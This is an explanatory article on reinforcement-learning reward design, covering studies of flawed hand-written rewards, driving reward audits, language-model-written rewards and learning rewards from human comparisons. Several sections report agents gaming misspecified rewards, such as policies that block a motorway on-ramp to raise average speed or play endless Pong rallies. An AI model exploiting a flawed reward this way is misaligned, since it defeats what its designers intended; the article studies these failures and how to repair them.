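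The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists by setting every reward to zero. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one that follows the seafront. The proof is valid, but it shows very little about what rewards can express. A car that never leaves is also optimal under the all-zero reward, which is underspecified by the paper's own definitions.

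A reward function can be more informative if it can give a separate number to every pair of a complete state and an action. It gives 0 to each action on the seafront route when taken in the state where the route requires it, 0 to ending the task at the destination, and −1 to everything else. The seafront drive then has a return of 0, and every other drive has a negative return. But somebody has to write out the whole route first, and the study's score tables can't always represent such a reward because they add up scores for separate facts.

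Adding up scores can also have the opposite effect and reward the robot for stopping before it reaches the goal. Rani and colleagues convert a goal into a reward function by giving the same number of points for each goal fact that is true when the robot ends the task. Suppose a goal has two facts, one already true and one that takes seven steps to achieve. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one point per fact, ending the task at once is worth 1, while ending it with both facts true is worth 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, so the robot does better by stopping at once.

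### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

People who work with reinforcement learning also overlook how rewards add up. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 of them, mostly PhD students, design a reward function for a simple task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking ends the thirst. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, could train as many agents as time allowed, and knew that the ten best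 results would earn a bonus of $10.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added some reward shaping, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to express the task, meaning that the policy with the highest return did worse than the correct one in at least one layout of the grid. Of the reward functions, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

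The main cause was that people judged each state by how good it seemed. 83% of the participants reasoned this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. It makes sense that having neither problem is best and having both is worst, but the sums come out wrong. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and leave out discounting:

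- An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the tenth, which averages 0.17 per step.
- An agent that goes to eat gets 0.3 on each of nine steps on the way there, if it is lucky enough not to become thirsty. It then eats for about ten steps, with a reward of 1 on nine of them and −0.35 on the last, when it becomes thirsty. The nine steps back cost 1 each. The total is 2.35 over 28 steps, or 0.08 per step.

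The agent therefore does best by drinking for ever and never eating.

The non-experts got 47% of the score tables right, and 47% of the experts wrote reward functions that worked in every layout. These figures happen to match, but the experts had a harder task because their reward functions had to work in 12 layouts and account for chance.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward function suits one learning algorithm and does badly with others. They checked the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had abandoned an earlier reward function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's early reward function kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over all of training, while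 the one they submitted kept it fed for about 1,000. The criterion is rather strict, because it ignores the algorithm and settings the participants had chosen, and one better result with any of the three algorithms counts against them.

A larger computer experiment supports the finding, though. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). A designer who sees an agent fail therefore can't easily tell whether the reward function or the algorithm's settings are at fault. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two reward functions, one that states the task and measures success and another that helps the algorithm learn.

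These results all come from one small grid, but designing reward functions by trial and error is common. In a survey by the same researchers, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function that way, and published reward functions for driving were also made this way.

### Letting a language model write the reward

People can avoid both formats by describing what they want in ordinary words and having a language model write the reward function. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method of this kind. Language models are good at writing code, but their training data contains few low-level robot commands, which also differ from one machine to the next. If the model writes a reward function instead, the robot can work out the commands itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes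 how a later system called Eureka automates trial and error by giving the model a summary of each training run and letting it revise the code.

A language model's reward code can contain the same sort of mistake as an engineer's. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walker in one attempt, without feedback. The function lowered the reward for speeds above 1 m/s and heights above 1.2 m, although the task allowed both. It also rewarded the walker for not moving. Training was slower when it started from this function than when it started from a simple reward for an upright torso. In a set of robot-arm tasks, however, the language model's reward was the best of three starting points.

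Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ROSETTA*, let people comment freely on what a robot arm has just done, and a new reward function follows from each comment. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model that can also process images receives the comment, earlier comments and a record of the robot's last attempt, and rewrites the comment as a clear request. One person first asked whether the ball could start further back and then said, "no, get it to the center." The rewritten request was to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.
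2. The model turns the request into a plan in words, with a reward for each stage of the task.
3. A second model writes the code. Questions about geometry and reward design then prompt it to check its work, which produces several versions.
4. The robot trains in simulation with up to three of the versions. The person watches the results, picks a favourite and can comment again.

One person found the robot "way too fast". The resulting code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever a measured speed exceeds 0.02. The person gave neither number, so the language model had to guess both, and the person could judge the guesses only by how the robot behaved.

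Srivastava and colleagues evaluated the system on 116 comments in five simulated settings, where the arm moved balls, cubes and household objects. The comments came in series of two to four, and the same person gave all the comments in a series and judged the resulting behaviour. After 86% of the comments, the person was more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the previous one. The robots succeeded in 87% of attempts on average, but the generated code defined what counted as success. Robotics experts therefore also read the code to check whether it matched the comment.

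The satisfaction figure is good, but the guidelines for commenters excluded some difficult requests and discouraged asking for several goals at once. In a comparison after a single round, Srivastava and colleagues report 33% better satisfaction with ROSETTA than with Eureka and a similar method, Text2Reward. The test suited ROSETTA because the other two methods were designed for several rounds of work on a fixed goal. According to the *ROSETTA* project page, these older methods did as well or better when people only wanted an improvement in the same task.

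People were not always most satisfied with the policies that succeeded most often. One person asked the robot to push a ball across the table to a place next to the bin. Some of the trained policies got the ball there by picking it up and putting it down. The person preferred one that pushed the ball gently, even though it never got the ball to the right place and had a success rate of zero. This person cared more about how the ball moved than where it ended up, which wasn't clear from the request.

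In another series, a person described the goal more clearly after seeing the results. They first wanted the robot to push a ball with a spinning motion, then suggested that it could just rotate the ball with its gripper. The system kept the old target position and required the ball to rotate on its way there, which left the person no more satisfied. The person then explained that the ball should spin in place, and gave the next attempt the highest possible rating.

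Errors can also pass from one reward function to the next. In one case, the code put the gripper's target 10 cm too high above an apple. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The next version of the code kept the error, and the gripper never went low enough to pick up the apple.

Some requests were impossible because the reward function had almost no access to the past. The paper's example is "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down." The most successful agents stopped 2 cm above the sphere and stayed there. Recording whether the pause had already happened would solve this, as the timer did for the braking rule.

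Missing measurements cause similar failures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, warns that generated code can be precise and still fail to capture the intention if the available variables leave out something important. The braking formula, for example, left out the jolt.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) combines words with comparisons. People name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare a robot's attempts on each one. They can then say that one attempt was faster and the other more careful without deciding which was better overall.

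## Reward functions that engineers wrote for driving

A car should arrive on time, hit nothing, obey the law and give its passengers a pleasant ride. Engineers who train cars with reinforcement learning usually combine such wishes in a weighted sum of features. One reward function for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives the car this reward at each step:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

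Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the other lane. A crash that causes total damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which is what the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The main deterrent is that a crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the points it would have gained on the rest of the route.

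This formula comes from one of 19 papers that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited. They took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from specialist driving venues. They picked ten of these arbitrarily for closer study and worked out the complete reward function of each, mostly by writing to its authors. Their eight checks look for the following problems:

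1. The reward includes shaping that may change which policy is best.
2. The return is higher for a drive that people agree is worse.
3. The return makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate that people would not tolerate.
4. Trained cars show unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages.
5. Something that matters, such as the passengers' experience, is missing from the reward.
6. Two features charge for the same thing, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car.
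7. The designers tuned the reward by trial and error.
8. The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a drive.

Knox and colleagues treat problems 1 to 4 as flaws in the reward function, and 5 to 8 as warnings.

### Paying for good habits

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake, or keep away from other vehicles. One penalised the car for having its turn signal on.

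These habits often go with good driving, but a car that follows them too strictly drives badly. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also applies when the car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In one racing-game project, the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, and the researchers reported that this was partly why it missed the best racing line.

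There is a safe way to shape a reward, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ that says how promising it is, and adds this to the reward for each step:

extra reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose Φ is minus the distance in metres from the lane's centre, and there is no discounting. A car that moves 1 metre to the side to pass a pedestrian loses 1 point and gets it back when it returns to the centre, however long it stays out. If the designer instead subtracts 1 point for every step spent 1 metre off-centre, a detour of 50 steps loses 50 points. Rewarding changes in Φ also removes the incentive to drive in circles, because a full circle ends in the state where it began and the extra rewards add up to zero. As long as Φ is zero wherever a drive ends, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

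Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or gave a guarantee of this kind, and only two acknowledged using it.

Even a small bonus for an intermediate step can keep an agent from ever reaching the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at an intermediate goal can average M/20 per step, which is more than it would average by going for the real goal, so the policy with the highest average reward never gets there. The example is artificial, but a driving reward that gives a bonus at every step for a useful position on the road has the same structure.

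### A crash halfway or a parked car

To check whether a reward function ranks drives correctly, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer that the car stay parked.

They could score nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions seemed impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows the estimated returns for four of the nine, including the two that gave the parked car the higher return.

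| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets in CARLA, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 125 m | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the audit prints −516, which leaves out the car's speed, but its later results match −2,342.)

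In the roundabout task, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second at 18 km/h and loses 10 points for a collision, about what it earns in a fifth of a second. It also loses 1 point for every second that passes. If an obstacle blocks the road permanently, the car soon loses more points by waiting than by hitting it. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general problem with rewards that penalize lost time, because the time penalties can add up to more than the collision penalty.

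The papers did not always state speeds and route lengths, so Knox and colleagues had to assume some of them to calculate the returns. They used a route length of 1 km when they had no better figure. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the projects used it in training. But most of the seven failures are too large for a different route length to reverse. One of the seven comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

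### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The two reward functions that passed could still be far too lenient about crashes, because the choice in practice is rarely between a certain crash and staying parked. A car that drives will usually arrive and occasionally crash. Knox and colleagues therefore asked how often it could crash before the reward function rated staying parked above driving.

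Let p be the share of drives that succeed, and G the return. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

For each crash, there are then p/(1 − p) completed drives, plus the half drive before the crash. The distance per crash at the break-even point is therefore

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

For example, suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100 points, which the car earns in proportion to its progress, and a crash costs C points. A parked car gets 0, a completed trip gets 100, and a crash halfway gets 50 − C. The equation becomes

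0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C)

which gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. The distance per crash is then ((C − 50)/100 + 0.5) × 10 = C/10 km. This makes sense, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and needs C/10 kilometres to make up for one crash. (If C is below 50, even a drive that is certain to crash halfway beats the parked car.)

With a crash penalty C of 100 points, equal to the reward for the whole trip, driving breaks even at one crash every 10 km. C has to be 10 million for the break-even rate to be one crash per million kilometres.

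Penalizing the car for waiting lowers the safety standard further. If the parked car in this example loses 20 points for failing to set off, then with C = 100, driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 7.5 km instead of one per 10 km.

The reward for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine, and it broke even at one crash per 1.02 km. The intersection reward broke even at one per 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans by multiplying that age group's usual rate by 37. By this estimate, these drivers travel about 2,000 times as far per crash as the strictest reward requires. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which makes people look somewhat safer than they are, but this can hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

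The car gains by crashing less under any positive crash penalty C, so the break-even rate does not predict how often the trained car will crash. But a low C makes riskier manoeuvres worthwhile in ordinary driving. With C = 100, a manoeuvre that earns 2 extra points is worth a 1% risk of crashing. With C = 10 million, the same 2 points justify a risk of at most one in five million.

Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in a common currency, so that the size of the crash penalty doesn't depend on tuning. Government agencies already price small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. If a trip is worth $1 per kilometre to the passenger, a reward in dollars would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. That rate is much stricter than the published rewards imply, though the method still requires prices for injuries,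 broken laws and everything else.

Another flaw, which a larger C does not fix, is that the example rewards progress in proportion to distance. One taxi service might always drop passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same progress on average, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the one that cancels.

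### Penalties that keep the car parked

A practical objection to large crash penalties is that they may teach a car that standing still is the best policy, because it crashes often when it starts learning. A car that stands still gains no driving experience and never improves.

In the 10 km example, a beginner that crashes once per kilometre earns 10 points between crashes. If the crash penalty C is above 10, it scores higher by staying parked. A car that crashes once per 100 km scores higher by driving as long as C is below 1,000. No single penalty suits both. Knox and colleagues see this as a problem for lenient penalties too, because a penalty low enough for a beginner becomes far too low as the car improves.

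They propose keeping the true reward strict and treating the leniency as temporary shaping. The engineer starts with a small crash penalty and raises it to its true value as the car improves, so the final policy is trained on the reward that people actually want. Another option is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one that imitates human drivers. Both approaches are plausible, but neither was tested in the audit, which leaves it to future work to show that cars can learn from stricter rewards.

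### Trial and error in driving

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, then changed the weights or the features until the car drove well enough. Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned this way can suit one learning algorithm and fail with others. Engineers may also train the final car for longer than the cars they used for tuning, which can lead to behaviour they never saw when they chose the weights.

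Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, such as one that lets a car collect points by circling for ever, and suggest that designers had noticed such loopholes and removed them by trial and error. They also accept trial and error when designers tune only the shaping, or when designers learn something about what they want by observing a trained car's behaviour.

Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Readers of the other nine could not have repeated the calculations above without asking the authors for the missing details.

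Three years after the audit, Abouelazm and colleagues found some of the same problems. Many rewards still used a fixed collision penalty, so they penalized a slight bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some rewarded speed or distance in any direction, including away from the destination. Nine of the reviewed papers had no comfort term. The researchers did not calculate returns or break-even crash rates, so their review doesn't show whether the most serious failures had become less common. It also doesn't show whether driving rewards written in 2025 and 2026 pass the eight checks.

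### Faster traffic with a blocked on-ramp

The audit examined what reward functions encourage, but a weak learner may never find the behaviour with the highest return. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the learner gets stronger. They deliberately wrote flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents' behaviour with the intended reward.

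One task was a simulated motorway with an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when too close to the car ahead. The learned policy set the acceleration of a few automated cars based on the positions and speeds of those cars and their neighbours. The true reward was higher for shorter commutes and less acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars, which seems like nearly the same measure.

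Small neural networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. This increased the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

The average speed can be higher when a car fails to merge. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 23 m/s, the average is 23 m/s. If it stops on the ramp and the other 20 drive at 25 m/s, the average is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8 m/s.

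The behavior changed abruptly from merging to blocking as network size increased. An engineer who had tested only smaller networks would have seen cars merge properly and had little reason to expect larger networks to behave differently. Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the policy could control acceleration while keeping network size fixed. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

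They tried four proxies in traffic, and three led to policies that did badly on the true reward:

- Replacing commute time with average speed led to the blocked ramp.
- Measuring speed only near the merge also failed, because it ignored the rest of the road.
- Charging too little for lane changes failed in another simulation, where a road narrowed from four lanes to one.
- Charging too little for acceleration did no harm.

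The researchers also tested proxies in a video game, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Across all their tasks, five of nine proxies failed, four of them suddenly. This doesn't show how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose the flaws. In the video game, larger networks scored better on both the proxy and the true reward, so stronger learners don't always do worse.

Average speed and the true reward were negatively correlated in the merging task, so an engineer might have noticed the problem by comparing them. In other tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, but the proxy still failed.

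Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the task with the average-speed proxy, they gave three simple detectors pairs of policies, one acceptable and one problematic. The detectors picked out the problematic policy 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The written reward as evidence

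Engineers usually check a reward function on a limited set of roads. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should take this into account. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and as good evidence only for situations like those the designer had in mind.

Suppose an engineer designs a driving reward on dry roads and forgets about rain. Because the roads were never wet, any weight on "driving fast on a wet road" would have produced the same behaviour during the design. The missing weight is therefore not evidence that the engineer wants the car to drive fast in the rain.

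The method expresses this with a probability. Let w̃ be the written weights, w the weights the designer may really have in mind, and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ is the return of that behaviour under the intended weights. A designer is thus more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour on the roads they considered, and β sets how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule turns this around:

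P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the designer writes anything. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), weights that give a high return to all behaviour would look like a good explanation of any reward the designer wrote.

Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because it requires working out the best behaviour for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either approximate it by sampling some of these rewards or treat the behaviour that the written reward produces as if the designer had demonstrated it.

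The result is a range of plausible reward functions, so the car needs a rule for choosing a trajectory when they disagree. Suppose driving fast on a wet stretch saves time worth 1 point, and the unknown weight adds −3, 0 or 3 points with equal probability. Driving fast has an average return of 1 and driving slowly has a return of 0, so a car that maximises the average drives fast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead pick the trajectory whose worst possible return is highest. Driving fast could return −2, which is less than 0, so the car slows down.

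"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small maps where a robot had to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The map for which the reward was written had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the written reward literally often went through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when software first sorted each square into the known types, because the robot could then mistake lava for the target.

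The experiments involved no people and used very simple environments. The method also assumes that the intended reward is at least approximately a weighted sum of the available features. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, and a car that brakes for every new kind of road surface would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer about unclear cases.

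### One reward for each environment

Tuning a reward function is frustrating partly because a change that fixes the behaviour on one road can make it worse on another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined those rewards.

Averaging the weights would not work. An engineer who writes a reward for a motorway may set the weight for pedestrians to zero because there are none, and this shouldn't cancel the weight they chose for a town street. Ratner and colleagues therefore use the formula from inverse reward design for each environment and multiply the probabilities:

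P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w)

The motorway reward then affects only the weights that matter on a motorway. The robot uses the average of the resulting range of weights, so this method leaves out the caution used in the lava experiments.

In one study, 30 people used sliders to set reward weights for a route across a grid with different terrains. In another, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. Everyone tried setting weights for each environment separately and for all the environments together. Handling the environments separately took 51% less time on average, and people found it much easier. In new environments, it also reduced the gap between the robot's return and the best possible return by 70%.

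Only the separate method used the probability formula, which could have made the comparison unfair. Ratner and colleagues also applied the formula to the rewards that people had written for all environments at once, and the separate method still did better.

In follow-up studies on the grid, the method had an advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, the trade-offs were easy with or without the method. With all five, people had to consider everything at once even in a single environment. The time savings were clear for five environments but not for three, seven or nine.

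As in the study by Rani and colleagues, the participants saw the intended behaviour and did not have to work out what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues hope the method will help with self-driving cars but did not test it on driving.

With thousands of possible roads, it also matters which ones the designer looks at. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program that chooses them. After each new version of the reward, the program works out which intended rewards are still plausible, then proposes the environment where the designer's next answer should reduce this uncertainty the most. These tend to be unusual situations in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour, so the designer can fix the reward before the car is on the road.

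The experiments tested the program on a simplified driving task, where a car moves to the leftmost lane past obstacles and other cars that hold a constant speed. They used both simulated designers and robotics experts. The car's behaviour in new situations improved faster with the environments the program proposed. But the program can only propose situations that its simulator can produce.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

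The designers in these methods still have to express each correction as a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, only ask which of two trajectories is better. They keep the written reward and learn a correction g, which they add to it at each step:

repaired reward = written reward + g

Their method repeats four steps:

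1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It collects trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller that works tolerably.
3. Someone compares trajectories from the two policies.
4. A neural network learns a new g from all the answers so far.

The training of g follows two further rules, which become weaker over time in case they are wrong. Where the written reward ranks two trajectories the same way the person does, g should stay close to zero. Where it ranks them differently, g should lower the score of the trajectory the person ranked lower and leave the other score unchanged. This assumes that written rewards usually fail by scoring something too high.

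In the merging task, a person might compare a drive in which the ramp is blocked to one in which the cars merge. The average-speed reward ranks the blocked-ramp drive higher, but the person prefers the one in which the cars merge. The correction should then subtract points for holding cars on the ramp and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the kind of tasks Pan and colleagues had built. It did at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and needed far fewer comparisons to reach a good policy. However, a program generated all the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. A person watching a recording of fast, smooth motorway traffic might not notice a car stuck on the ramp.

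## The simulated backflip: a reward learned from comparisons of clips

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to correct a written reward, but comparisons can also replace it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips without writing a reward function for the task. The robot, Hopper, is a single leg with a few joints, and researchers usually train it to hop forward.

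A target state can't describe a backflip. The robot starts and lands in the same upright position, so it would meet the target without moving. Nobody can demonstrate the movement with Hopper's body either, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

### How the robot learned

The training has three parts:

1. The robot acts in the simulator, and a standard learning algorithm trains its policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
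2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each about 1.5 seconds long, from these attempts and shows them to a person. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model, a small neural network, to the answers so far.

All three run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the person answers. It starts with random movements. As it improves, the clips show better attempts, and the person's answers refine the reward model for those attempts.

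The program trains three reward models on different samples of the answers and picks the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagree most. This is a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours that the simulators' own rewards do not describe:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Human time |
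|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900 | under an hour |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, moves forward on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| A car keeps level with other cars in the video game Enduro | about 1,300 | no separate figure |

Contractors on other tasks took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that pace, 1,300 answers take 65 to 108 minutes. The robot needed far more experience than the person had time to watch. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 pairs of clips add up to about 45 minutes.

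Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The car in Enduro stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this. The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos and the researchers' descriptions. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the backflip is not evidence that untrained people could have taught it.

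Better evidence comes from tasks with a known reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the robot and used only to measure success. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm gave most of these answers. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and equally useful as answers computed from the true reward, except in one task where they were more useful. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, which helped it learn.

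The results were less even on seven video games, with 5,500 human answers for each game. In some games, the agent did as well as or better than an agent trained on the true score. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

### Writing the backflip reward by hand

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to design a reward for such behaviours by hand. The OpenAI post reports that they then managed to write one for the backflip in two hours:

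reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint effort is large when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. The robot did flip with this reward, but OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant than the flip learned from comparisons. OpenAI is judging its own method here, though its post shows both animations.

So experts can write a reward for a backflip, though it takes them at least twice as long as the comparisons did. Backward rotation is an obvious feature to include, but the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 are as hard to choose directly as the weight on braking was.

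A video of a good backflip could replace both the formula and most of the comparisons. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), the reward is a network's rating of how similar the robot's movement is to one video. However, the video in this study showed a robot trained on a hand-coded backflip reward, so making it still required a formula.

### From choices to rewards

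The person gives only a choice, while training needs a number for each step. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over clip 1 and clip 2. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

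Under the formula, a mistake is almost impossible when the difference is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the probability at 95%.

The program fits the reward model by minimising a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answers that people actually chose:

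loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ · log P(2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all comparisons except those answered "can't tell", which the program discards. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are swapped. For a tie, both are ½.

Suppose again that the predicted sums are 3 and 2, and leave out the random answers. If the person chose clip 1, the comparison adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If they chose clip 2, it adds 1.31, and training changes the model much more, raising the predicted rewards in clip 2 and lowering those in clip 1.

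### What the answers leave undetermined

A clip might have two steps, a crouch and a jump. Rewards of 1 for the crouch and 2 for the jump have the same sum as rewards of 3 and 0, so both predict the same answers whenever the two steps appear together, and comparisons of whole clips can't be used to determine which step was good.

The difference matters once the robot can do one step without the other. With rewards of (1, 2), crouching twice returns 2, and crouching then jumping returns 3. With (3, 0), crouching twice returns 6, and crouching then jumping still returns 3, so the robot gets more reward by staying down.

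Further comparisons can correct this. When the robot starts to crouch all the time, the person compares clips of crouching with clips of jumping and prefers the jumps. To fit these comparisons, the reward model has to assign a higher reward to jumping than to crouching. This only works if the person keeps comparing new clips while the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

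Comparing single moments would tie each answer to a single step, but in tests on the robot tasks, it would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same results. A still picture would also be hard for people to judge, because it doesn't show whether an upside-down robot is turning or falling. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was going on.

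Comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted answers stay the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a change can reverse what a robot should do in a task that ends when it reaches its goal. A robot that loses 1 point per step should hurry, but adding 2 makes it earn 1 point per step, so it should never arrive. This problem could not occur with Hopper because all its attempts had the same length.

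Consistent answers can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. In an example by Knox and colleagues, a safe action is worth 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to win or lose. A loss is worth −10 points, so the risk is worth taking if a win is worth 11 points but not if it is worth 9. A person who always picks the clip with the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make fewer of them when the difference is large.

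### People may judge the choices, not the sum

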